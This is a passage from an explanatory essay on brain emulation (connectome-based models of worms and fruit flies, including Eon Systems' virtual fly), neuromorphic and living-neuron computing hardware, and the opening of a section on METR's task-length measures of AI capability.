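According to Horgan's article in Scientific American, Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute pointed out that neither simulation had senses or a way to move, and that their activity looked like that of a brain asleep or having an epileptic seizure. Sejnowski still wrote that reverse-engineering the brain was "becoming increasingly plausible", but Horgan used Sejnowski's evidence to argue that it wasn't.

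In 2015, Markram and his colleagues published Blue Brain's main result, a digital reconstruction of about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex, with some 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The team had no connectome of that tissue, so they used an algorithm that drew on statistics from experiments to place synapses where the branches of simulated neurons came close together. The model reproduced several patterns of activity that the team had not tuned it to produce. But a human brain has nearly three million times as many neurons, and the simulated cortex was not part of an animal that could act.

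By then Markram also had a much larger project, the Human Brain Project, which the European Commission had chosen in 2013 for a ten-year programme with a planned budget of about a billion euros. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists criticised its narrow approach and its management in an open letter. Markram lost control of the project the following year, and its focus shifted from simulating a whole human brain to building tools for other researchers. By the time it ended in 2023, it had spent around 600 million euros and produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, a shared platform for data and simulations called EBRAINS, and large neuromorphic computers such as SpiNNaker. Neither it nor Blue Brain, which closed in 2024, produced a working simulation of a human brain.

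Horgan was right about the ten years. One of his reasons has also held up well, since Zanichelli and colleagues say it is still not known which biological details an emulation needs. Markram had hoped to use general principles to fill in what nobody had measured. The more successful projects since then have started with small animals and mapped them first.

### The worm

*C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with some 300 neurons, is the smallest of the usual laboratory animals. Its connectome, the first of any animal, appeared in 1986 after 15 years of work. The team's computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, was not powerful enough, so they traced neurons by hand with coloured pens on printed photographs. Researchers have since mapped about ten more worms, but nobody has a convincing emulation of one. Sceptics often cite this, since a human brain has nearly 300 million times as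 many neurons.

This is partly because the wiring is only part of the worm's nervous system. Most of the worm's neurons seem to signal with smooth changes in voltage instead of spikes, so a simple spiking model does not describe them. The worm also has more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can carry signals between neurons not connected by a synapse. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and watched how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often did not travel as the wiring diagram would suggest, because some bypassed the synapses.

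Recording from a worm's neurons is also surprisingly hard. Schons reports that the best recordings cover about half the neurons in a worm held still, and less than a third in one moving freely. A crawling worm bends into coils, and its head swings by nearly twice its own width each second, so software loses track of which neuron is which.

Some attempts have partly succeeded. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that crawls, although its simulated nervous system drives the body without getting any information back. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm responds to its surroundings and moves in a realistic zigzag. Real worms also learn to avoid smells associated with harm, search systematically for lost food, and sleep. Quilee Simeon and colleagues took another approach, training artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms. These networks could predict neural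 activity for up to about 20 seconds, but they are simulations in the strict sense because they don't have to match the worm's wiring.

The worm is strong evidence that a connectome alone is not enough to emulate a brain, but weaker evidence that emulation cannot work, because researchers have never had complete recordings of a worm to build a model from.

### A fly's brain from its wiring

The fruit fly has hundreds of times more neurons than the worm, but in some ways it has been easier to model. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing. People then spent 33 person-years correcting the first version, according to the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*).

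In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned this map into a very simple working model. Every neuron was an identical leaky integrate-and-fire unit. The strength of a connection was the number of synapses in it times a constant, which was the same for the whole brain and was the only number the researchers adjusted freely. A separate program had predicted from the microscope images which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. With these settings, a resting neuron fires if about 160 excitatory synapses on it become active at once.

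They then activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. In the model, activity spread through the brain to MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the base of the proboscis. MN9 fired in every run with the correct connection strengths but in only 1 of 100 runs when the researchers shuffled them at random, so the response depended on the fly's particular wiring.

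The largest test covered 106 types of neuron in the feeding region. The model predicted that activating 11 of them would make a fly extend its proboscis and that activating the other 95 would not. When the researchers used light to activate each type in living flies, 10 of the 11 caused the fly to extend its proboscis, as did 4 of the 95. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. Because only 14 types had any effect, predicting "no effect" every time would have scored 87 percent. It is more impressive that the model found 10 of those 14 with only one false alarm.

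Of the 164 predictions the researchers could check, 91 percent were right, or 84 percent without the test of 106 types. Some of the predictions were new. Researchers had thought that taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to slightly salty food. The model predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from eating something very sweet, and experiments confirmed both points.

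The model's failures also suggest what it is missing. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. A real fly can start an action by removing inhibition from a neuron that is already active, and the model missed a neuron that seems to work this way. The model also got a neuron called Usnea wrong. Blocking the production of neuropeptides in Usnea had the same effect on real flies as silencing it, which suggests that Usnea works partly through these chemicals, which the model leaves out.

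Kempner Institute's *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* describes another successful model, which narrowed hundreds of neurons down to 10 types likely to coordinate how flies groom their antennae. The researchers tested one type in living flies and found that it helps by suppressing competing movements, as predicted. A connectome is therefore a useful guide to what neurons do. But these models cover a few reflexes and little of a fly's other behavior, such as flying, courtship and learning.

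### Eon's fly and its 91 percent

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and ate. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced "We've uploaded a fruit fly" and claimed "91% behavior accuracy" (Andregg, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, 2026). Millions of people saw the posts.

The company explained the system two days later in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). It joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints, and ran them in a loop:

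1. Something happens to the body, such as a leg touching sugar, and the program activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates its response.
3. The program reads the activity of a few neurons that normally carry commands out of the brain, and translates it into instructions such as "turn" or "go forward".
4. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

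Separate controllers, trained to imitate the walking of real flies, move the legs instead of the brain model. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, turn the brain's commands into steps. Eon's system has none of these neurons. Eon's team set by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. The company called the flickering visual system in the video "decorative" because it had little influence on what the simulated fly did.

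Andregg's announcement does not explain how anyone calculated the 91 percent, and the technical account contains no accuracy figure. The number almost certainly comes from the 164 predictions in the 2024 paper, because the percentage is the same, Andregg credits that paper for the neuron model, and its lead author, Philip Shiu, is now Eon's head of engineering. If so, the 91 percent measures how often a model with no body correctly predicted things like which neurons respond to sugar or trigger feeding, not how much of a fly's behavior the virtual fly reproduces or how realistic its movements are. Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross gave a figure of 95 percent in a post that appears in Human Progress' *The first multi-behavior brain upload*, and attributed it to the earlier model without a body. That figure matches the 101 out of 106.

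Eon's critics mostly objected to the word "uploaded". *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, a blog post, points out that a short script could replace the connectome and produce much the same video: if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise walk forward. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body that can already walk can turn even a badly timed signal into a proper step, which hides the brain model's mistakes.

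Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington made the point with an experiment. Her team connected a simulated worm nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained a network to translate between them. The fly walked, even though its simulated nervous system was a worm's. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes Shiu as accepting that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

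Brunton's team trained their translator by trial and error, whereas Eon describes hand-chosen settings and ready-made walking controllers. The experiment therefore can't show exactly what happened inside Eon's system, but it does show that realistic walking is poor evidence of a realistic brain. The shuffled connections in Shiu's 2024 study were a good check against this problem, and Eon published nothing comparable for the fly with a body.

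### The male fly and the video games

Adding a nerve cord would fill one of the gaps in Eon's model, and researchers have now mapped one. In June 2026 *Nature* published a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord together. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a system of local circuits that cooperate, with less central control than many had assumed. In September *Cell* published the male equivalent, mapped from a single animal (Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome*). It contains about 166,700 neurons, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map so far.

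The data were free to use, and within days people were posting videos of "fly brains" playing computer games. Gizmodo's *Google mapped a fruit fly's brain* describes one developer who fed each frame of the shooting game Doom to the model's sensory neurons and used the resulting activity to control the game. In another project, Super Mario jumped and kept bumping into walls.

Mineault looked for the source code behind such demonstrations and concluded that most of those he could check did not close the loop from sensing to action. In a closed loop, what the fly senses would pass through its own wiring and determine what it does, which would change what it senses next. Mineault found several ways in which this failed to happen:

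- The fly that played Beat Saber, a game of hitting blocks in time to music, had practised one song so thoroughly that it hardly used what it saw. It could not play other songs.
- Some projects added a flexible network on top of the connectome and trained that. The added network could learn the game whatever was underneath it.
- Others used backpropagation to change the connections themselves. A large enough network can learn many tasks this way, so success reveals little about the fly.

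Mineault enjoyed the demonstrations and thought they might lead to some real science. But he regards a full loop through an intact connectome as an unsolved research problem, even with the nerve cord included. Anyone who claims to have solved it could test this by running the same task with randomly shuffled wiring. If the shuffled fly plays just as well, the connectome's specific wiring does not contribute to the performance.

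### What a connectome leaves out

A connectome shows which neurons connect and how many synapses they share, but not how strong those synapses are. Suppose neuron A has 10 synapses on neuron C, and neuron B has 20. Shiu's method gives B twice as much influence as A. If each of A's synapses is three times as strong as each of B's, A has more influence, and the model ranks them in the wrong order. Mineault lists other missing quantities, including the delay at each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. Electron microscopes produce grey images that show shapes but give little information about the molecules that determine these quantities.

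Shiu's model also leaves out neuromodulators and hormones. A hungry fly responds to sugar differently from a full one, but the model doesn't represent hunger, so it responds to the same input in much the same way every time.

The third gap is plasticity, the way synapses change with experience. Microscope images show the brain only as it was at death. If a fly had learned to avoid a smell, its synapses might contain some visible trace of this, but the images do not show the rule by which those synapses would have changed the next day. Andregg acknowledged that Eon's fly cannot form long-term memories. A copy of a person with the same limitation might remember the person's childhood but forget a conversation it had that morning.

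Recordings from living brains can supply some of the missing numbers, but recording alone is often not enough. If neurons A and B always fire together just before neuron C does, the recording doesn't show which of them makes C fire. Researchers have to activate A alone and see whether C fires. Ideally, they would do this for every neuron and then map the same animal's brain. No one has recorded even 90 percent of the neurons in any animal at once precisely enough to detect every spike.

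The closest effort so far is a project on a young zebrafish. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded around 70,000 of its neurons while it responded to moving images and other stimuli, then scanned the same brain. The project has cost more than 10 million dollars since 2019. The paired data should show how well researchers can infer what a neuron does from its shape and connections. This matters a great deal for mammals, because a dead mammal brain can be preserved for years while researchers image it, but no known method can record every neuron in a living one.

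Zanichelli and colleagues set a minimum standard for a brain emulation on the website of their report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. An emulation must include nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome and different types of cell, and it must work at the speed of spikes. A model that meets this standard could still be a bad copy, and Shiu's model doesn't meet it because it treats all its neurons as the same type.

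### Mice, people and scale

For mammals, researchers have only small samples:

| Animal | Neurons | Largest map with individual synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | Whole nervous system |
| Fruit fly | 166,700 | Whole brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.00007% of the brain |

The mouse sample comes from the visual cortex and contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software found the synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. In the human sample, they had fully checked 104 of about 16,000 neurons. American projects now aim to map about 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 percent, of a mouse brain by 2028.

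From the male fly to a human is a factor of

86,000,000,000 / 166,700 ≈ 516,000.

Even this understates the work, because human neurons are bigger and have more connections. A human brain therefore has around 2 million times as many synapses as a fly's brain and some 30 million times the volume. Microscopes have to photograph that volume, and at the resolution tracing requires, the images of one human brain would fill at least a zettabyte, or a billion one-terabyte drives.

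The largest completed map has grown from 300 neurons to 166,700 in 40 years, a factor of about 560. At that rate, a map of the human brain would take about another 80 years. This is a crude forecast, because almost all the growth came in the last decade, when software began doing most of the tracing.

Costs have fallen quickly as well. The first worm connectome cost about 16,500 dollars per neuron in today's money, and recent maps of small animals cost about 100 dollars per neuron. At that price, mapping a mouse brain would still cost 7 billion dollars and a human brain 8.6 trillion. To map a human brain for a billion dollars, the price would have to fall to about one cent per neuron.

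Three techniques might lower the cost of mapping a brain. Expansion microscopy uses a material like the one in nappies to swell brain tissue by up to twenty times, so that synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes and coloured labels can pick out particular molecules. The research organisation E11 Bio gives neurons different combinations of proteins, which makes them easier to tell apart. Google's PATHFINDER software is trained to recognise what real neurons look like and, according to Schons, cuts human checking by a factor of about 80. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that checking a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, on top of $200 million to $300 million for the images. Schons now thinks the whole map could cost between $100 million and a few hundred million dollars.

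Computers are less of an obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain needs one or two terabytes of memory, and a human one about a thousand times more, which would take a large data centre. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, taking about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. But the team had guessed most of the wiring from a scan of one researcher's head that was far too coarse to show single cells, and each simulated neuron had several times fewer synapses than a real one. Markram's complaint about Modha's cat applies here too, because the right number of neurons doesn't make a brain if nobody knows how they connect.

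A new project at Stanford will train a model of the human brain on data that scientists plan to collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about whether the project is feasible or useful. Since nobody can record all the neurons of a living person, the model will have to learn from much less complete data. It may predict some brain activity well, but it would still be more like the diary-trained language model than an emulation.

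Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a young fish within three to eight years, for about 100 million dollars. If that works, he suggests a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later, between the late 2060s and the end of the century. His budget for the human emulation also depends on further savings, because he estimates that a human connectome would cost 100 billion dollars at current equipment prices. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* likewise puts a human emulation a few decades away.

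These are guesses by people who want the field to succeed, and Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 report, owns shares in Eon. But they are better founded than Markram's, because they start from measured costs and make further work conditional on success in a small animal. Faster progress in AI could shorten the timelines, though Schons doubts it will by much, because so much of the work is preparing and imaging real tissue, and chemistry limits how fast that can be done.

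Schons expects modellers to combine data from many brains, because no single brain will supply enough. The first human emulation would therefore probably not be a copy of any one person. It might think like a person in general, without any individual's memories or personality.

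## Building brain-like hardware

Engineers who build neuromorphic hardware borrow a few of the brain's physical features to make chips that are faster or use less power, rather than copying a whole brain.

### Moving data costs more than using it

In an ordinary computer, the processor and the main memory are separate. The processor fetches a number from memory, works on it and sends the result back, all in time with a clock. Engineers call this traffic the von Neumann bottleneck, and according to Riaz's *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*, it can account for a substantial share of a computer's energy use. In a brain, the strength of a synapse both stores information and helps process the next spike, so nothing has to be fetched. A neuron also does little when it receives no spikes.

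In 2014 Mark Horowitz of Stanford University estimated that, on a typical chip, multiplying two 32-bit numbers took about 4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching one such number from a separate memory chip took about 640. A program that fetches a number and uses it in one multiplication therefore needs about 644 picojoules, nearly all of it for the fetch. If it uses the number in 64 multiplications before discarding it, the fetch adds only about 10 picojoules to each, for a total of about 14 per multiplication.

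Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, save energy by handling many requests together in a batch, so that each weight they fetch is used for all of them. A GPU handling a single request wastes most of its energy, so it is easy to beat on energy efficiency.

### Twenty watts

The brain uses 20 watts, or 0.48 kilowatt-hours a day. According to *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, 2026), Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, uses this figure as a benchmark because a rack of AI hardware draws thousands of times more. But a rack usually serves many people at once, so the comparison means little unless both are doing the same task.

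DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, ran a language model with 8 billion weights on IBM hardware that drew 10 kilowatts, as much power as 500 brains. The system served 28 users and produced about 9,600 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, using roughly 1 joule for each. Someone who writes 40 words a minute spends 1.5 seconds on each word, during which the brain uses 30 joules. The machine therefore used about a twentieth as much energy per word as the writer's brain.

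This doesn't make the machine more efficient at thinking. A small language model can draft a polite email but can't write everything a person could in the same time. The writer's brain, running on 20 watts, was also keeping her upright and letting her hear, and nobody knows how much of that energy went to writing. The comparison also leaves out the energy used for learning. Running a brain for twenty years takes about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, while the energy for training a model is used once and shared across all its users.

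### SpiNNaker

SpiNNaker, a machine at the University of Manchester, has a million simple digital processors. It receives spikes as short messages that identify the neuron that fired. When a message arrives, a processor looks up that neuron's synapses in nearby memory and adds their effects to the voltages of the neurons it is simulating. In *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026), Oliver Rhodes, who works on neuromorphic systems at Manchester, says the processors go to sleep when no spikes are coming in.

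Steve Furber, who led SpiNNaker's design, told an Arm podcast that its purpose was to run realistic models of brain functions in real time. A standard test is a model of about a square millimetre of sensory cortex, with 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. In 2018 James Knight and Thomas Nowotny ran it on a single GPU at about half the speed of a real brain. The GPU was faster than SpiNNaker was at the time and used as little as a fourteenth of the energy. Two years later Rhodes and colleagues ran the model on SpiNNaker in real time, which no GPU had done, using about as much energy as a modern GPU. Matching the GPU's energy use was respectable because SpiNNaker's chips were much older technology, but this was the kind of work it was built for.

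Its successor, SpiNNaker2, has 152 processors on each chip instead of 18. It also has circuits for multiplying matrices, the large tables of weights in ordinary artificial networks, so it is not limited to spiking models.

### Loihi 2 and Hala Point

Intel's Loihi 2 is a research chip with 120 cores, each of which has its own memory and can simulate up to 8,192 neurons. Users can program how a neuron responds, and a spike can carry a number instead of being a plain pulse. The cores send a message only when the value isn't zero. Suppose 1,000 neurons each connect to 1,000 others. An ordinary chip does a million multiplications at every step, but if only 50 neurons fire, an event-driven chip like Loihi 2 processes only 50,000 connections.

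In 2024 Intel put 1,152 of these chips into a box the size of a microwave oven, called Hala Point. It holds up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws at most 2,600 watts. Intel compares its neuron count to an owl's brain. Synapses are harder to match, because Hala Point has about 110 per neuron and a human brain has more than 1,000. Matching the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take about 780 of these boxes and 2 megawatts, or 100,000 times the brain's power. Hala Point can run 20 times faster than a brain, so the boxes would use 5,000 times the brain's energy for the same amount of simulated activity.

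Intel also announced an efficiency of 15 trillion operations per second per watt, equal to or better than that of GPUs. According to the small print, the test network received random noise as input, had 90 percent of its connections removed, and kept only 10 percent of its neurons active. The figure therefore shows how efficient the hardware can be under favourable conditions, but not how well it performs any task.

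Tests on real tasks are more informative. In *All On-Board* (2026), a network on Loihi 2 learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, a standard exercise in which the only choices are to push left or right. Training took less than a thousandth of the energy an ordinary processor needed. A GPU also used around a thousand times more energy than Loihi 2, but the researchers did not treat this as a fair comparison, because the GPU version ran the simulated cart differently and used more precise numbers. The task is also too small to use much of a GPU's capacity, since GPUs are designed to do thousands of calculations at once.

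Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, moved closer to mainstream AI by adapting a language model with 370 million weights. Most of the weights can take only three values, one positive, one negative and zero, so the model can replace most multiplications with additions and skip the zeros. They estimated that Loihi 2 would generate 41.5 tokens per second at 0.4 joules per token. Two ordinary models of similar size, running on a small Nvidia GPU for portable devices, achieved at best about 15 tokens per second and 0.7 joules per token.

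But the chips were not running the same model. One of the two GPU models averaged 51 percent on a set of language tests, compared with 40 percent for the model on Loihi 2. Abreu and colleagues also ran their own model on an H100, a large Nvidia GPU for data centres. The H100 used over 20 times as much energy per token as Loihi 2 when generating text for one user, but only a quarter as much when reading a 16,000-token prompt. A GPU can read many prompt tokens together, so it uses each weight many times per fetch, but it has to write its answer one token at a time.

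*Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites a larger energy saving for Loihi 2, up to tenfold compared with small GPUs. A tenfold saving would be useful in a phone or a robot, but it is far smaller than the factor of thousands that comparisons with the brain suggest.

### Analogue chips

SpiNNaker and Loihi 2 calculate a neuron's voltage, whereas an analogue chip uses a real voltage that behaves like the neuron's. A capacitor with a resistor across it gains and loses charge just as the leaky model neuron does, so the circuit solves the model's equation by running. Ulmann and colleagues attribute the speed of analogue computers mainly to this approach, because all the parts work at once without fetching instructions from memory.

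BrainScaleS, developed at Heidelberg University, is built this way. The current chip has 512 neuron circuits and about 131,000 synapses, and the neurons send one another digital spikes. The circuits are so small that they run about 1,000 times faster than a brain. A voltage that would take 20 milliseconds to leak away in a neuron takes 20 microseconds on the chip.

In 2021 Julian Göltz, Mihai Petrovici and colleagues used the chip to recognise handwritten digits, a task that most engineers regard as solved. Darker pixels produced earlier spikes, and the first of ten output neurons to fire gave the answer. The chip used 8.4 microjoules per image and got 96.9 percent right. For comparison, they listed a GPU running a different kind of network, which used about 850 microjoules and got 99.2 percent right. The analogue chip used about a hundredth of the energy but made about four times as many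 mistakes.

Other analogue chips do the arithmetic of ordinary neural networks with electric currents, without using spikes. Each weight is stored as the conductance of a component, which is how easily it conducts electricity, and stays there during the calculation. The current through the component is the voltage multiplied by its conductance. With 0.2 volts on a component of 5 microsiemens and 0.3 volts on one of 10, the currents are 1 and 3 microamps. If both flow into the same wire, it carries 4 microamps, which is the weighted sum that an artificial unit needs.

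The components in these chips vary, drift and pick up noise. When IBM researchers ran a speech-transcription network on such chips in 2023, they used about 140 million memory components for 45 million weights, and the network was still slightly less accurate than the software version.

### NorthPole

IBM's NorthPole keeps memory beside the processing but does not use spikes. It was developed by a team led by Dharmendra Modha, whose cat-sized simulation had annoyed Markram in 2009. The chip has 256 cores, each with its own memory, and runs ordinary artificial networks with weights of 8, 4 or 2 bits. Once the weights are loaded, only inputs and outputs move on or off the chip.

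*Neural inference at the frontier of energy, space, and time* (2023) compared the NorthPole chip with a GPU made with similar technology on a standard image-recognition test. NorthPole processed 25 times as many images per joule. The Next Platform identifies the GPU as Nvidia's V100, which was already several years old.

A year later Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024), in *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, tested a language model with 3 billion weights on 16 NorthPole cards and on several newer GPUs. These are some of their results:

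| Hardware | Requests at once | Milliseconds per token | Tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| H100 | 16 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| L4, a low-power GPU | 1 | 9.3 | 1.5 |
| L4 | 64 | 46.3 | 19.2 |
| NorthPole | 28 | 1.0 | 42.2 |

IBM's headline figure, that NorthPole is 72.7 times more energy-efficient, comes from the first row. Against an L4 with a full batch, it is only 2.2 times more efficient. NorthPole is still impressive because it is fast and efficient at the same time, while a GPU has to trade one for the other. But the comparison probably favors NorthPole a little, because the researchers assumed that each GPU drew the same power at every batch size, and the GPUs worked with more precise numbers.

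Keeping everything on the chip limits how much each chip can hold. Each NorthPole has 224 megabytes of memory, so the 8-billion-weight model needed 84 cards in six servers, although it would fit easily into the memory of one H100. DeBole and colleagues estimate that a model with 120 billion weights would need 440 cards. The cards used less than half of the 10 kilowatts, and the servers, fans and other equipment around them used the rest.

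### Why GPUs still do most of the work

Training is the main obstacle for spiking chips. Backpropagation relies on calculating how a small change in a weight would change the output. If a neuron's threshold is 15 millivolts and its voltage rises from 14 to 14.5, it still doesn't fire, so the output doesn't show that the change was in the right direction. Researchers get round this by treating the threshold as a smooth slope during training. The method works fairly well, but they usually train on GPUs. Even NorthPole, which doesn't use spikes, only runs networks trained elsewhere. DeBole and colleagues needed eight H100 GPUs for up to two weeks to adapt the 8-billion-weight model to the chip's low precision.

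Low precision also causes problems. Abreu and colleagues found that their language model kept its accuracy with 8-bit weights and 16-bit signals between units. When they cut the signals to 8 bits too, in the version suited to the chip's arithmetic, the model's score fell by more than a tenth.

Software is another obstacle. A programmer with a new idea for a network can usually have it running on a GPU the same day, using tools that thousands of people have improved over many years. On Loihi 2, Abreu and colleagues had to write low-level code for the neurons and find substitutes for operations as basic as a square root. Rhodes acknowledges that keeping information close to where it is used restricts which algorithms the hardware can run.

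Finally, the networks that people most want to run suit GPUs, partly because researchers designed them on GPUs. In a typical language model, most units are active at every step, so a chip that saves energy by skipping inactive units would save little. A network with sparse activity would suit neuromorphic chips better, but many people wouldn't switch to one unless it performed about as well as a dense network.

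### What the engineers expect

The nearest applications are small devices that constantly watch or listen. Riaz describes cameras in which each pixel sends a signal only when the light reaching it changes, which saves power and avoids motion blur. Operators already use them in space to track debris. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* mentions Speck, a chip that combines such a sensor with a spiking processor and uses 0.7 to 15 milliwatts on typical vision tasks. The Australian company BrainChip sells a neuromorphic processor for cameras and sensors. Giacomo Indiveri, a neuromorphic engineer in Zurich, suggested to Physics World that a wristband could monitor its wearer's body signals and raise an alarm without a phone.

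Riaz expects a range of specialised chips to work alongside GPUs instead of replacing them. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, told Physics World that he was interested but sceptical, and questioned whether the approach would beat steady progress in digital chips. The results for GPUs with full batches give his doubts some support.

A general-purpose replacement is much further away. Tan wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years developing a new architecture for Intel, which may or may not be neuromorphic. Rhodes cautions that too much about the brain remains unknown for anyone in the field to use it as a blueprint. Petrovici's group also works in the other direction, using its hardware partly to investigate how networks of spiking neurons compute, according to Theoretical Neuroscience Podcast's *On neuromorphic computing*.

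### Computing with living neurons

Some researchers skip the imitation and use real neurons. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, described DishBrain, a layer of about 800,000 human or mouse neurons growing on a grid of electrodes. They connected it to a simplified version of the video game Pong:

1. Electrodes in one area stimulated the neurons. The choice of electrode indicated the height of the ball, and the rate of pulses indicated its distance from the paddle.
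2. The computer compared the activity in other areas of the dish and moved the paddle up or down accordingly.
3. If the paddle hit the ball, the neurons received a brief, regular burst of pulses. If it missed, they received four seconds of irregular ones.

The neurons had no built-in incentive to win, so the researchers relied on a theory that neural networks change in ways that make their input more predictable. Under this theory, unpredictable feedback after a miss would work as a kind of penalty. In 20-minute games, average rallies became longer after the first five minutes, but not in dishes that received no such feedback.

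This is reasonable evidence that feedback changed how the neurons responded, but the improvement was small and the play was poor. Most of the criticism was about the claim in the paper's title that the neurons "exhibit sentience". In 2023, Fuat Balcı and a large group of other neuroscientists objected that the experiment didn't support this claim. Kagan's team had defined sentience as responding to sensory input through an adaptive internal process, which is far less than most people mean by the word. The task doesn't require living tissue either. In 2019, Timo Wunderlich and colleagues taught a prototype BrainScaleS chip with 32 analogue neurons to play a simple form of Pong.

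Cortical Labs began selling a commercial version, the CL1, in 2025 for about 35,000 dollars. It keeps neurons alive for up to six months. In early 2026 a programmer used one with about 200,000 neurons to play Doom. It played better than chance but much worse than a human beginner. His system included an ordinary artificial network that learned to translate between the game and the cells, so, as with the videos of fly brains, it is hard to tell how much of the play came from the neurons. The company says a rack of 30 units draws up to 1,000 watts, or about 33 watts each. That is more than a whole human brain draws, because pumps, heating and electronics use most of the power.

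Brain organoids are small clumps of neural tissue grown from stem cells. In 2026 a team at the University of California, Santa Cruz, trained mouse organoids on the same pole-balancing task that Loihi 2 had learned. The organoids reached a good standard in about 46 percent of attempts when the electrical feedback was well chosen, compared with less than 5 percent when it was random. They had lost the skill after 45 minutes without practice.

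Keeping the tissue alive is becoming less of a problem. Tangermann (2026), in *We Are Admittedly Creeped Out by These Chunks of Human Brain Matter*, reports that researchers kept human organoids alive for five years, up from the previous record of 694 days. Their aim was to study how the brain develops, and nobody has shown that an older organoid computes better. A dish of 800,000 neurons also has less than a hundred-thousandth as many as a human brain, and none of the wiring that a brain acquires by growing inside an animal.

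### Whether thinking machines need any of this

None of these experiments involved a task that only brain-like hardware can do. In most of them a GPU did the same job, sometimes more accurately, and the difference was in time and energy. The AI systems that now prove theorems also run on digital chips doing dense arithmetic. Intel hopes that neuromorphic systems will let language models learn continuously from new data, but the hard part is finding a learning rule that adds new knowledge without damaging the old. Such a rule could also run on a GPU, though it would perhaps take more time and energy.

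The slow progress of neuromorphic chips is therefore a poor reason to think that general machine cognition is far off. Energy could still limit what people do with it. Suppose a machine able to do a skilled person's job needed 100 kilowatts, 5,000 times as much as a brain. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost 10 dollars an hour, which many employers would pay. But a robot's one-kilowatt-hour battery could run it for only 36 seconds. If the machine needed 100 megawatts, the electricity would cost 10,000 dollars an hour, and hardly anyone could afford to use it for ordinary work until engineers developed more efficient hardware.

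## What current AI systems can do, and what researchers say is missing

The strongest AI systems run on GPUs, and by late 2026 they could finish programming jobs that take a skilled person about a week. But they also misread pictures that most people find easy. Researchers disagree about whether more training will fix such errors or whether today's systems lack something a general thinking machine needs.

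### Measuring ability by the length of a task

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures how hard a task is by how long a skilled person needs to do it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from programming, machine learning and computer security, and software can check the results. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system then attempts each task six times.

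METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

P is the system's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the system's 50 percent time horizon. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the system has a 1 in 3 chance of completing a 16-hour task and an 80 percent chance of completing a 2-hour one.

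The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system can work alone. AI systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A system's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so it doesn't have an even chance at every task at its horizon. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

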